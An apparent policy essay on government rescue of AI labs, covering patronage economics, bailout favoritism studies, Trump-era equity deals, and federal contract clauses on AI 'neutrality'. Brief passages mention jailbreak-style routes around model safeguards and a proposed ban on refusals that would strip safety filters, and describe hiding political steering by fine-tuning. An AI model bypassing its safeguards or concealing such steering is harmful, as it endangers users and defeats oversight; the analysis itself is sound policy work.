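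Michael's standard is that a company's rule is undemocratic if it goes beyond what Congress has passed. By that standard, a loan clause that officials invent in a weekend negotiation needs some defense too. The technology writer Gruber (2026) sided with elected leaders over contractors in the Anthropic dispute, but noted that Congress had played no part in it, or even in the renaming of the Department of Defense, which only Congress can do.

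Harder (2026) reported in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* that the White House answers critics of its equity deals by saying that companies take part voluntarily. That shows the owners' consent, but a content rule attached to a rescue loan mainly affects the chatbot's users, who are not party to the loan.

A better reply is that voters also elected the president, and Congress has already given the executive broad powers. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers share the results of their safety tests. Congress can also stop a president it disagrees with. The UnPopulist, a critic of the equity deals, writes that Republicans in Congress could have ended them at any time. This is a respectable defense of terms that resemble what a statute already allows, such as priority for defense orders. It is a weaker defense of a content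 rule, because officials would struggle to find a statute that supports one. Congress's failure to cancel a deal is also weak evidence that it approves, because a bill to cancel one needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

Congress might grant the authority later. The Senate's defense bill would let a Pentagon office buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries through 2037, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. AI labs are not on the list. The bill would also require the Pentagon to give congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past investments. A coalition opposed to the purchases warned that government ownership could serve "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas" even with congressional approval. It could, but legislators would at least have to vote on the agenda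 in public to pass a statute.

### Lawful uses that may not be safe

Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing laws on surveillance and security, which he has called robust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the technology has changed what the laws permit in practice. Location records, browsing history and social contacts may each be innocuous, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of every citizen's life. When only human analysts could do this work, the labor it required protected most people, so legislators had less need to forbid it.

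Many of the rules on autonomous weapons that Michael relies on are the Pentagon's own. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the department is also writing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Grading by risk is sensible, but the department that writes the rules and can amend them also wants the weapons.

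Defenders of the state can answer that Congress should update the law if it is out of date, and that a company's chief executive has no special right to fill the gap. Amodei agrees with much of this. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he argued that Congress needs to set formal limits because technology is outpacing the law. The two sides therefore differ mainly about what should happen until Congress acts. Wiblin suggests that a farsighted defense secretary might welcome a supplier's limits, since they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor.

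A lab being rescued would find it much harder to keep its limits during that period. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It lost its Pentagon work and went to court, where a California judge ruled for it and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against it, according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode. Its public offering still succeeded. A lab with only a month's cash left would probably give in, and the military could then do whatever an outdated law allowed.

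### The same power in opponents' hands

Some people on the left also want elected officials to direct AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would put half the stock of the top AI companies into a public fund. His bill would also let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026). Sanders says AI's future must not be "decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley" (New Kerala, *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'*, 2026), which is close to Hegseth's complaint about tech executives. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics in some respects (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026).

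Schneier and Sanders (not the senator) are also making a judgment about content when they say they want "democratic values" in the models of public labs. Some of what they mean is easy to check, such as refusing advertisers' money to promote brands and training only on properly licensed data. But the phrase alone does little to define those values, since Amodei also used it to explain why he would not let the Pentagon use Claude without limits, as The Week's *Anthropic becomes the face of AI resistance in Department of Defense feud* reported.

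One test of anyone's sincerity is whether they would accept the same power in their opponents' hands. Americans may soon face that test, since Democrats won the House and Senate in November. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals, looking ahead to 2028. According to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, former Biden official Doug Farrar said the stakes in the AI supply chain could give leverage to a president "of either party", especially a Democrat who wants to regulate the industry. Other former Biden officials suggested that a Democratic president could build on Trump's precedent by pressuring gun and oil companies.

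Sacks does not accept the exchange. In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he warned that government ownership of AI would lead to systems that "rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity" and work against conservatives. He can still consistently defend the neutrality order he designed, because it covers only what agencies buy. But a content rule for a rescued lab's public chatbot would be closer to what he warned about than to that order. Representative Sean Casten, a Democrat, objects to government stakes in public companies no matter who is in power, calling them "so, so, so dangerous".

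The test could be used to object to any public power, since every such power, including command of the army, eventually passes to the other party. Voters can remove officials if they dislike how they use it. That is a good answer for priority military access, which both parties might want, but a poor one for content rules, because voters may ask the chatbot about the officials they are judging. If its answers sway them, the party in power can use the rules to avoid being voted out for abusing them.

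It is easier to trust a political opponent with a testing requirement than with the power to stop a model's release, even if the law grants that power for safety reasons. The amount of help a model gives a novice with a pathogen doesn't depend on who is president. But when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June over a reported way around its safeguards, it gave no evidence or specifics, according to The Cairo Review. A supporter of the administration might have trusted it to have a good reason, but few would trust the other party in the same way.

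## The case against rescue: politicians favor their friends and visible results

Some people would refuse to rescue an AI company whatever it promised in return. Even if an elected government is entitled to set terms, they expect officials to use that power to help their allies or to get results that voters will notice before the next election. Economists have modeled how this happens and tested the idea on past bailouts. The Trump administration's dealings with Intel, U.S. Steel and Nvidia provide more recent evidence, although none was a rescue in Block's sense.

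### Reasons for refusing

Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the company that owns Bloomberg News, objects to government ownership of companies. In a column carried by The Korea Herald, he argues that once the government owns part of a company, "favoritism and cronyism take root" and regulators stop being impartial. He also argues that managers make politically safe decisions, large firms find it easier to shut out small ones, and the public eventually pays for bailouts. He fears that politics would distort the models' output. If AI companies pay the public too little, he would change the tax code. Bloomberg was writing about stakes in thriving companies, such as the 5 percent that OpenAI reportedly offered, so his argument counts against taking shares in a rescue but applies less to a plain loan.

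In a report on bailouts for the Open Markets Institute, Scherer finds that governments have usually justified them by saying that a company is important, meaning that its collapse would spread or weaken the country, or that it is worthy, meaning that it is sound but has been hurt by an outside shock. He argues that the AI industry is neither vital nor strategically important, that its collapse would not spread as a bank's would, and that a bailout would encourage more reckless investment and damage trust in democracy. But he also says that a stock market crash would probably do more economic harm today than ever before, with eight technology companies making up 36 percent of the S&P 500 in March 2026. He can reconcile this with his case against a bailout only if the government could protect households without saving the companies, which is roughly what he recommends.

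In The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), the Revolving Door Project argues against a rescue partly because supporting one could hurt Democrats. George W. Bush signed the 2008 bank bailout, but 47 percent of Americans in a Pew survey wrongly thought it had begun under Obama, and voters punished Democrats who supported it. The crypto industry benefited when the Biden administration rescued depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, then spent record sums to help elect Trump. This may be good electoral advice, but it gives only Democrats a reason to oppose a rescue.

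The group also expects any AI bailout by this administration to be corrupt. It points out that AI executives spent heavily to elect Trump, and alleges that securities regulators went easy on crypto firms that had put money into his family's ventures. This argument would be much weaker under another president, but the worry about reckless investment would not. The group adds that a lab's assets would survive bankruptcy, so someone who objects mainly to rewarding reckless investors could accept the government buying them at that point, though Bloomberg could not.

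### How a subsidy buys political support

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), the economists Shleifer and Vishny tried to explain why state companies so often employ more people than they need. Air France was notoriously overstaffed, and some Italian state steel plants employed people but never produced anything. Politicians know about this waste and do little to stop it. Shleifer and Vishny argue that politicians want the extra jobs because the workers who hold them, and their unions, give political support in return.

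The model has a politician, a manager who acts for the private shareholders, and a Treasury that supplies money but doesn't bargain. It separates cash-flow rights, which determine who gets the profits, from control rights, which determine who decides how many unneeded workers the company employs. People usually lump the two together as ownership. Each of the four combinations describes a different kind of company and roughly matches a possible outcome of an AI rescue.

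| Who decides on extra jobs | Who gets most of the profit | Kind of company | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | Treasury | Ordinary state company | Nationalized lab |
| Politician | Private owners | Regulated private company | Private lab with government vetoes |
| Manager | Treasury | State company run commercially | Public lab with independent managers |
| Manager | Private owners | Private company | Lab that has only taken a loan |

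Let *E* be the number of unneeded workers, *w* the wage of each, and *T* the subsidy, after subtracting anything the Treasury gets back as a shareholder. The extra jobs are worth *B*(*E*) dollars to the politician. The subsidy costs him *V*(*T*) in trouble with taxpayers and the finance ministry. This is generally less than *T*, because he is spending the public's money. If bribes are impossible and the manager controls employment, the two can make a deal that benefits both whenever

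*T* > *wE* and *B*(*E*) > *V*(*T*).

For example, suppose a private company could hire 1,000 workers it doesn't need for $100,000 each, or $100 million in all. A politician offers a subsidy of $110 million, so the owners make $10 million. The jobs are worth $70 million to him and the subsidy costs him the equivalent of $50 million, so he gains $20 million. Taxpayers pay $110 million for unneeded work, but they are too numerous and poorly organized to bargain for stopping the deal.

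A politician who controls the company can make its owners spend the $80 million they would otherwise have earned on 800 of the unneeded workers, without offering a subsidy. When the Treasury owns the company, those jobs use public money, which causes him political trouble. So as long as the politician keeps control, giving private owners more of the profits leads to more unneeded jobs and a smaller subsidy. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a regulated private company may waste more than a public one. For an AI lab, this makes a government veto more worrying than a large government holding of non-voting shares.

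According to Shleifer and Vishny, both the Treasury and politicians would rather nationalize a money-losing company than subsidize its private owners, because politicians then get more of what they want for a smaller subsidy. A takeover of the kind Schneier and Sanders propose might therefore cost the public less than a generous loan and still give officials more opportunity for patronage.

The model also helps explain why a company's distress matters. Subsidizing a profitable company can cause a scandal, because the money goes to people who are already rich. Shleifer and Vishny call this a "decency" constraint, and show that it can stop a profitable private company from trading political favors for subsidies. It doesn't stop a company that is losing money, because politicians can say the subsidies save jobs. A lab that burns tens of billions of dollars a year would be in that position.

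However, if politicians and managers can bribe each other freely, who owns or controls the company doesn't affect the subsidy or the number of jobs. The politicians and managers choose whatever suits them best jointly and use bribes to divide the gain. Careful ownership rules can therefore help only where bribery is difficult.

Labs employ comparatively few people, so politicians would probably want favors other than jobs from them. Shleifer and Vishny give examples of such favors. French politicians wanted the Concorde, Italian politicians wanted factories in the south, and the state bank Crédit Lyonnais lost billions on loans to friends of the Socialist Party. A rescued lab might put a data center in a contested state or keep the president's friend in charge. The same reasoning applies to any favor that officials value and that costs the owners less than the subsidy.

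But in their model, Shleifer and Vishny assume that officials want political support rather than the public good. They defend this by pointing to well-understood industries such as coal mining, where politicians knowingly keep inefficient pits open. They accept that a rival theory, in which politicians mean well but know too little, is plausible for new and uncertain research projects. Frontier AI is much more like a research project than a coal mine. Honest officials could still agree to a bad rescue, because the lab would know far more than they would about its models and costs.

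### Why safety wins little political support

The model does not include safety, but a safety condition can replace the extra jobs. In the earlier bargaining example, any part of the owners' $35 billion limit that officials used on favors would be unavailable for safety. A self-interested official would choose the conditions that brought the most support per dollar they cost the owners.

Safety does badly in that competition because its benefits are hard to see. Suppose a safeguard prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 3 percent chance of happening each year. Without the safeguard, an official with two years left in office faces about a 6 percent chance of the accident. Over 20 years the chance rises to about 46 percent, but by then other people will be in office. If the safeguard works, nothing happens and nobody thanks the official who insisted on it. The drawbacks appear much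 sooner, as a delayed product, a lower share price or a complaint that China is catching up.

Officials have more reason to act against an AI hazard when the danger becomes public, and they sometimes do, as when they restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. But an official responding to public alarm has more reason to halt a famous product than to pay for years of dull measurements. Officials would also value safety conditions more if voters punished them for rescuing a lab without imposing any. The Revolving Door Project's account of 2008 shows that voters do punish politicians over bailouts, although they seem to have been angry about the rescue itself and the lack of accountability.

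Politicians may also avoid some rescues because they are unpopular. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, subsidies and favors both shrink as spending public money becomes more politically damaging, provided bribes are impossible. But officials can reduce that damage by giving help that the public is less likely to notice.

### Connected companies in past bailouts

In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), Faccio, Masulis and McConnell tested whether governments favor companies with political ties. They identified 450 listed companies in 35 countries that had such ties at the start of 1997. In most of them, a top officer or large shareholder was a head of state, minister or member of parliament. Others had ties through relatives or friends, or ties that earlier researchers had documented. The economists matched each company with an unconnected one of similar size, usually in the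 same country and industry, and searched news reports for bailouts between 1997 and 2002.

Governments bailed out 51 of the connected companies (11.3 percent) and 20 of the others (4.4 percent). The connected companies were still more likely to be bailed out after the economists controlled for other differences. Rescued companies with connections also performed worse than those without, at the time of the bailout and over the next two years. This suggests that governments accepted weaker candidates if they had connections.

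Malaysia accounts for 17 of the 51 connected bailouts, but the ratio is still two to one without it, at 34 to 17. Most of the difference came from countries receiving loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, which is a more serious problem for applying the study to the United States. In the other countries, governments rescued 5.1 percent of connected companies and 2.5 percent of their peers, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The sample had only ten connected American companies, one of which got a bailout.

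Ties through relatives or close friends made no visible difference either. Governments rescued four of the 57 companies with such ties, and four of their unconnected peers. The group is small, but it is the one most like a lab whose owner is close to the president. The study also counted rescues without comparing their terms, so it can't show whether connected companies got easier ones.

*The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) offers better American evidence from the program through which the Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 financial institutions in 2008 and 2009. Regulators didn't disclose who had applied, so Duchin and Sosyura used company filings and press releases to determine the application status of 537 public firms, about 90 percent of those eligible. This let them compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones.

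After they controlled for size, financial condition and other official criteria, every kind of political tie they measured went with a higher chance of approval:

- 9.1 percentage points for a bank with a director who worked or had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator
- 6.3 points for a bank based in the district of a member of the key House finance committee
- 7.6 points for a large increase in lobbying spending (one standard deviation)
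- 5.0 points for a similar increase in contributions to committee members' campaigns.

After the most connected banks got the money, their stock returns fell by 1.4 percentage points a quarter relative to those of the least connected recipients, and their profitability fell too. There had been no significant difference between the groups beforehand. If connected banks had just been better at explaining their finances to officials, they should have done better than other banks. Duchin and Sosyura also tested ties that shouldn't have helped, such as donations to candidates who lost or a link to a regulator that had ended before the program began. These had little effect, which makes it less likely that some unmeasured quality of well-connected banks explains the result.

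The study is strong evidence that favoritism can affect an American rescue, even one with published criteria, disclosed lobbying and outside audits. It is weaker evidence about the rescue of a frontier lab. Duchin and Sosyura excluded the largest initial investments because those banks mattered to the whole country, and a lab rescue would probably resemble one of those excluded cases. With only a handful of labs, nobody could repeat the statistical comparison, and officials would find it easier to argue that their choice was unique. The study also can't show whether a well-connected lab would escape a burdensome safety condition, because it examined who got the money, and the banks gave the Treasury preferred shares on largely standard terms.

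Elections can influence when a government helps. According to Duchin and Sosyura, Dinç (2005) found that government-owned banks outside the United States lend more in election years to gain support. Faccio and colleagues cite Brown and Dinç (2005), who found that governments in emerging markets tended to wait until after an election to bail out banks. The findings are compatible because a new loan is popular and a bailout usually isn't. An American administration might offer a lab a low-interest loan for a data center before an election and rescue the lab afterward. But the US government doesn't own ordinary commercial banks, so the closest parallel is lending by federal agencies.

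Political ties may also make a rescue more likely by allowing a company to borrow too much. Faccio and colleagues cite several studies, including Khwaja and Mian (2005) on borrowers in Pakistan, for the finding that connected companies carry more debt than their peers. Lenders may expect the government to save such a company, or politicians may have pressed them to lend. Either way, a lab with friends in office could build up more debt than a less favored competitor. Evidence from Pakistan can't show how large the effect would be for American labs, which have raised much of their money from investors who accept the risk of losing it.

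### Washington's growing portfolio

The Trump administration has been buying into companies so quickly that favoritism is a practical question. The Cato Institute counted 40 companies in October 2026, and CBS News reported 41 in December. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 49 investments, worth $30.8 billion (Osmonbekov, *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, 2026). The totals differ partly because Cato leaves out deals by the Development Finance Corporation, which a 2018 law allowed to buy shares (The National, *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?*, 2026).

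The administration says it wants to reduce China's hold on important industries, secure American supply chains and give taxpayers a share of the gains. The choice of industries fits that explanation, since in June chips and critical minerals accounted for nearly 95 percent of the money, according to figures in WTOP News' *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026). White House spokesman Kush Desai said the stakes get taxpayers "a good bargain" and encourage private investment, according to Business Standard's *Trump administration invests $10 bn in private firms for national security*.

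The choice of companies within those industries is harder to explain. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden official, told WTOP News that much of it seemed to be about building a portfolio. Officials arranged several deals in weeks, whereas the Biden administration had spent many months evaluating companies for grants and loans. Some analysts welcomed the urgency, but Business Standard also reported that some firms had avoided meeting officials for fear of having to hand over shares. None of this proves favoritism, and researchers could test for it as Duchin and Sosyura did only if they knew which companies had asked for money and been turned down.

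Outsiders can't easily check the portfolio as a whole either. Fortune found at least four agencies hold the stakes and none keeps a complete list, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*. The bank program had a special inspector general and congressional oversight, but the new portfolio has neither. Duchin and Sosyura found signs of favoritism in the bank program despite that supervision.

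The Intel deal shows how the administration bargains. The government acquired its stake in the company in August 2025, weeks after Trump had called for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. It paid largely with grants that Congress had already funded. The White House describes such deals as voluntary, but Intel's board didn't think it had much choice, according to shareholder lawsuit records described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026). A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board papers also recorded advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the company should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration".

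Intel was struggling but not about to fail, so the administration can evidently put heavy pressure on a company that doesn't need a rescue. The terms also favored a visible gain over an enforceable duty. Under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel, the government could reclaim the money in some circumstances, but the new deal removed those provisions, according to Asianet Newsable. In return the government got shares whose price anyone can look up. Mint reported that they were worth about $41 billion in October, after reaching $61 billion, and Trump often boasts about the gains. A president could boast about a rescued lab's share price in the same way, while a testing requirement would produce no such number and might lower the price.

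However, the government's stake in Intel is passive and has no board seat, and about a third of the shares are in escrow until the company makes progress on a Pentagon chip program. The escrow is a performance condition, so equity deals can still include some public duties, though this one serves military supply rather than safety.

U.S. Steel is closer to the arrangement that worried Shleifer and Vishny. Besides its veto over plant closures, the government can name a board member and has the final say on cutting production and moving jobs overseas, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nippon Steel gets the profits, but the government can prevent job cuts without paying for the jobs. This may protect workers and towns that deserve help, but an official can use the same veto to protect a plant in a swing state. The government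 got these powers by approving a sale, without spending public money. Refusing to rescue a lab would therefore not keep politics out, because officials might still have to approve its buyer.

The president also owned shares in some of these companies. His accounts began buying Intel stock in March 2026, months after the government's purchase had lifted the price. Asianet Newsable reports that nobody has alleged insider trading, and that the White House says his assets are in a trust managed by his children.

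### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

In November 2026 the Trump administration persuaded Nvidia to rehire its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned on November 12. Days after his resignation, the board said it didn't plan to bring him back. Trump argued for his return at a press conference on November 20, and he, Vice President JD Vance and other officials lobbied the board over the following weekend. On November 23 the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him.

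The administration's leverage over Nvidia came from law enforcement and its other powers over the company, not from a rescue. According to Osmonbekov, Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he had assured the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company at the time. If a president gave a failing lab a similar assurance, it would be a form of covert support.

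The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the board. One of the Post's unnamed sources said the law could have forced Nvidia to move more production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law* reports that an unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened" and that neither man had made such a proposal.

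Even if the Post's account is right, it doesn't show that officials threatened Nvidia with the law. It was unclear whether the idea had reached Trump or the company, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors didn't see the discussions as a threat. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the law, doubted it would have allowed the plan and thought export controls would have been more effective, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. Trump's statement about enforcement is much better evidence of pressure, because he made it himself.

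The administration gave economic and security reasons. Trump called Huang a "national treasure" and said that officials had found no national security problem "after a lot of research". He and Vance reportedly believed that only Huang could calm the financial markets. Nvidia's share price had fallen, and the stock market soared when Huang returned. A president worried about a crash would have had an understandable reason to act even if he had never met Huang.

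But Huang was also an ally who had traveled with Trump to China. Trump's accounts had bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia stock in September, and CBS News reported that he owned millions in Nvidia shares while he was pushing for Huang's return. There is no public evidence that the holdings influenced him. The episode can't show whether Trump acted out of friendship or concern for the markets, since either would have led to the same decision.

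Nvidia's case shows more clearly how a visible result can outweigh a security worry. Some senior Republicans joined Democrats in objecting to Huang's return. Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned about letting China obtain advanced American chips, and Newt Gingrich, a close Trump ally, wanted Congress to investigate. The Business Times reports that Democrats also promised to investigate after they take control of Congress in January. The rise in the share price was visible within hours, but any harm to security might stay secret for years. The administration had earlier let Nvidia sell some chips to China for 15 percent of the revenue, and later allowed sales of a more powerful chip for 25 percent. The government may have judged those sales safe, but taking a share of the revenue doesn't make them safer.

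Nvidia's directors gave way even though their company could do without federal money, which a failing lab could not.

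## Whether a rescue would bring ideological rules for model output

In 2025 the federal government began putting a content rule into its contracts for AI models. Vendors who dislike the rule can stop selling to the government. But officials who wanted political conditions in a rescue could copy the rule's wording into a loan agreement. Drafts of the rule also show what officials first asked for and what they accepted after companies objected.

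### From an executive order to a contract clause

President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, his order against "woke" AI, on July 23, 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put accuracy and objectivity first and to indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them, so a model can still write a campaign speech on request.

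The order instructs agencies, so it binds a company only through a contract. In December the White House budget director required agencies to include terms on the two principles in every new request for bids on a language model, and to add them to existing contracts where practicable (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Vendors must supply at least their usage policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's training, its hidden instructions, the outputs it blocks and the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

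The memorandum exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source license and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It doesn't cover government regulation of how anyone else uses AI. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract for default.

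Vought also told agencies to label the terms "material to eligibility and payment". According to an analysis published by Mondaq (2026), this could expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for false invoices. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, so a government that rescued a lab after that might have to decide again how to apply the order.

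The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, had already added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing list in August 2025. An official said then that the agency wanted models with "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. On March 6, 2026, the GSA proposed a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that went well beyond the two principles. Under the clause, the government would get a license to use a model for any lawful purpose, and the model "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

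Companies objected, and GSA published a second draft in June and a final clause on September 28. The main changes were:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Vendor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Diversity programs | Named as a "dogma" | Not named | Not named |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | Ban not restored |
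| Suspension | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Vendor's share of shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped by the contracting officer | At most 25 percent of the order |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |

The neutrality rule became stricter in June, then looser in September. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) points out that without the words "commercial efforts", a contractor could no longer excuse a biased model by citing its supplier's normal practices. More than 75 comments followed. One trade group wrote that contractors who only resell or adapt a model cannot "guarantee model neutrality", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The data company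 Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The September clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments, but keeps the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It also applies to fewer contracts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when the government is buying a product in which the language model is a "material feature" and is feeding its own data into the model or getting data out of it. The clause doesn't cover a contractor's private use of a chatbot for office work.

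The changes were mostly met with relief. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" and took the changes as a sign of how unworkable the neutrality requirement was, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw less room for political abuse but thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of EFF worried about the testing language because "ideological content" means different things to different people.

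GSA could soften its own clause but not the president's order, and vendors must still document their compliance with the principles on request. On October 20 the Pentagon sent its buyers three templates for enforcing the same principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates contain sample text for selecting disclosures, requesting bids and writing contracts, which buyers can adapt to each purchase. According to the covering memo, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. A lawyer who had to draft a rescue quickly could therefore start from the contract language in these templates.

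### The ban on refusals

The March ban on refusals would have given officials the most power over a model, and lawyers disagreed about whether it remained in the June draft. Ramsden and Loring (2026), two lawyers at Jones Walker, wrote in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* that it did. Jenner & Block found that it was gone, along with the license for any lawful purpose. Jenner & Block's account is more convincing because it cites the paragraph that replaced the old license and describes the new limits. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the same narrower license, which covers only the work in the contract and the product's commercially available features. Accounts of the September clause by Will and Mondaq do not mention the ban returning.

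The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where they conflict. That matters less now than in March, when the clause expressly banned refusals and so conflicted with usage policies that limit what a model will do. But GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking, and could presumably restore the ban the same way.

The ban appeared while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over limits on military use, and FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* noted that the draft echoed the policy at issue in that dispute. GSA would have applied a demand made of one company to every AI vendor on its main list. It dropped the demand after the vendors objected, which they could risk doing because they had other customers.

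### How a developer would comply

A developer can change a model's political answers at several stages. It can choose which texts the model learns from, or fine-tune the model afterward by training it on sample answers that people or other models have graded. After training, it can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's question, or choose which documents the model can look things up in. It can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers.

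A developer can limit some of these changes to one customer. If an agency wants a chatbot that presents both parties' arguments on immigration, the developer can put that in the agency's system prompt and leave everyone else's alone. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a developer that didn't want to change the public's model would have to maintain and test two versions. The September clause calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy and objectivity. A developer that changes its training to comply might find it cheaper to change the model for everybody, although no public evidence shows that a lab has done so because of the clause.

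Anyone with a copy of a system prompt can read an instruction in it to avoid criticizing the president. If the developer instead trains the model on thousands of examples in which it politely changes the subject, there may be no written instruction to find. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see therefore has some value, because it gives developers a reason to put political choices in writing. A rescue condition could keep those choices visible by requiring the lab to publish every instruction it gives its chatbot on political subjects.

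### Measuring political slant

Researchers can detect slant, but their results depend heavily on what they count. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected about 180,000 judgments of the answers from some 10,000 ordinary Americans. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, second, although xAI advertises itself as free from bias. When the researchers told the models to answer neutrally, respondents found the answers less slanted.

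Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, instead tested whether models help both political sides equally well. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. A Claude model then graded whether the two answers in each pair matched in depth, quality and willingness to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

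xAI thus did badly in the first study and well in the second. The studies didn't test the same versions of its models, which may explain part of the difference. But a model can also write equally good speeches for both parties and still lean left when someone asks it what the minimum wage should be. The first study would count that as slant and the second might miss it. Anthropic also designed a test on which its own models did well and used one of them as the grader, so an agency would want somebody else to repeat it.

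An official choosing a pass mark would have a lot of discretion, and one who knew the scores in advance could choose a mark that favored a friend's company. A mark of 95 percent on Anthropic's test would have approved Gemini, Grok and one Claude model and rejected the other Claude model and GPT-5. A mark of 85 percent would have rejected only Llama. With 1,350 pairs, the ordinary margin of error around a score of 94 percent is about 1.3 points either way, so chance alone could explain why one Claude model would have passed at 95 and the other failed.

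Neither study establishes what a neutral answer is. Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate. The evidence overwhelmingly supports answering yes, but some conservatives will think that answer leans left. The order's first principle requires the accurate answer, but a test of the second principle based on public perception would count that answer against the model. An agency could avoid the conflict by testing models only on questions of value, such as how high taxes should be, but it would then have to decide which questions count as questions of value.

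Under the March draft, GSA could run its own tests at any time and had no duty to reveal them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But if the tests stay secret, the developer can't tell whether a failing grade reflects bias or an official's taste, and nobody outside the government can check. The June draft required the government to disclose its tests if it used them against a vendor, according to Jenner & Block. A rescue contract could go further by having an independent group keep the questions secret until after each test and then publish them with the results.

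### Safeguards and disclosures

The refusal ban is the clearest case of a content rule that could have made models more dangerous. The March draft said vendors would not have to retrain anything, and Mondaq concludes that the ban was aimed at the safeguards around the model, including system prompts, filters and limits on use. A lab that discovers a new trick for getting hacking instructions out of its model can add a filter much sooner than it can retrain the model. Many rules against helping with weapons or break-ins are company policies that no statute requires, and the ban had no exception for them.

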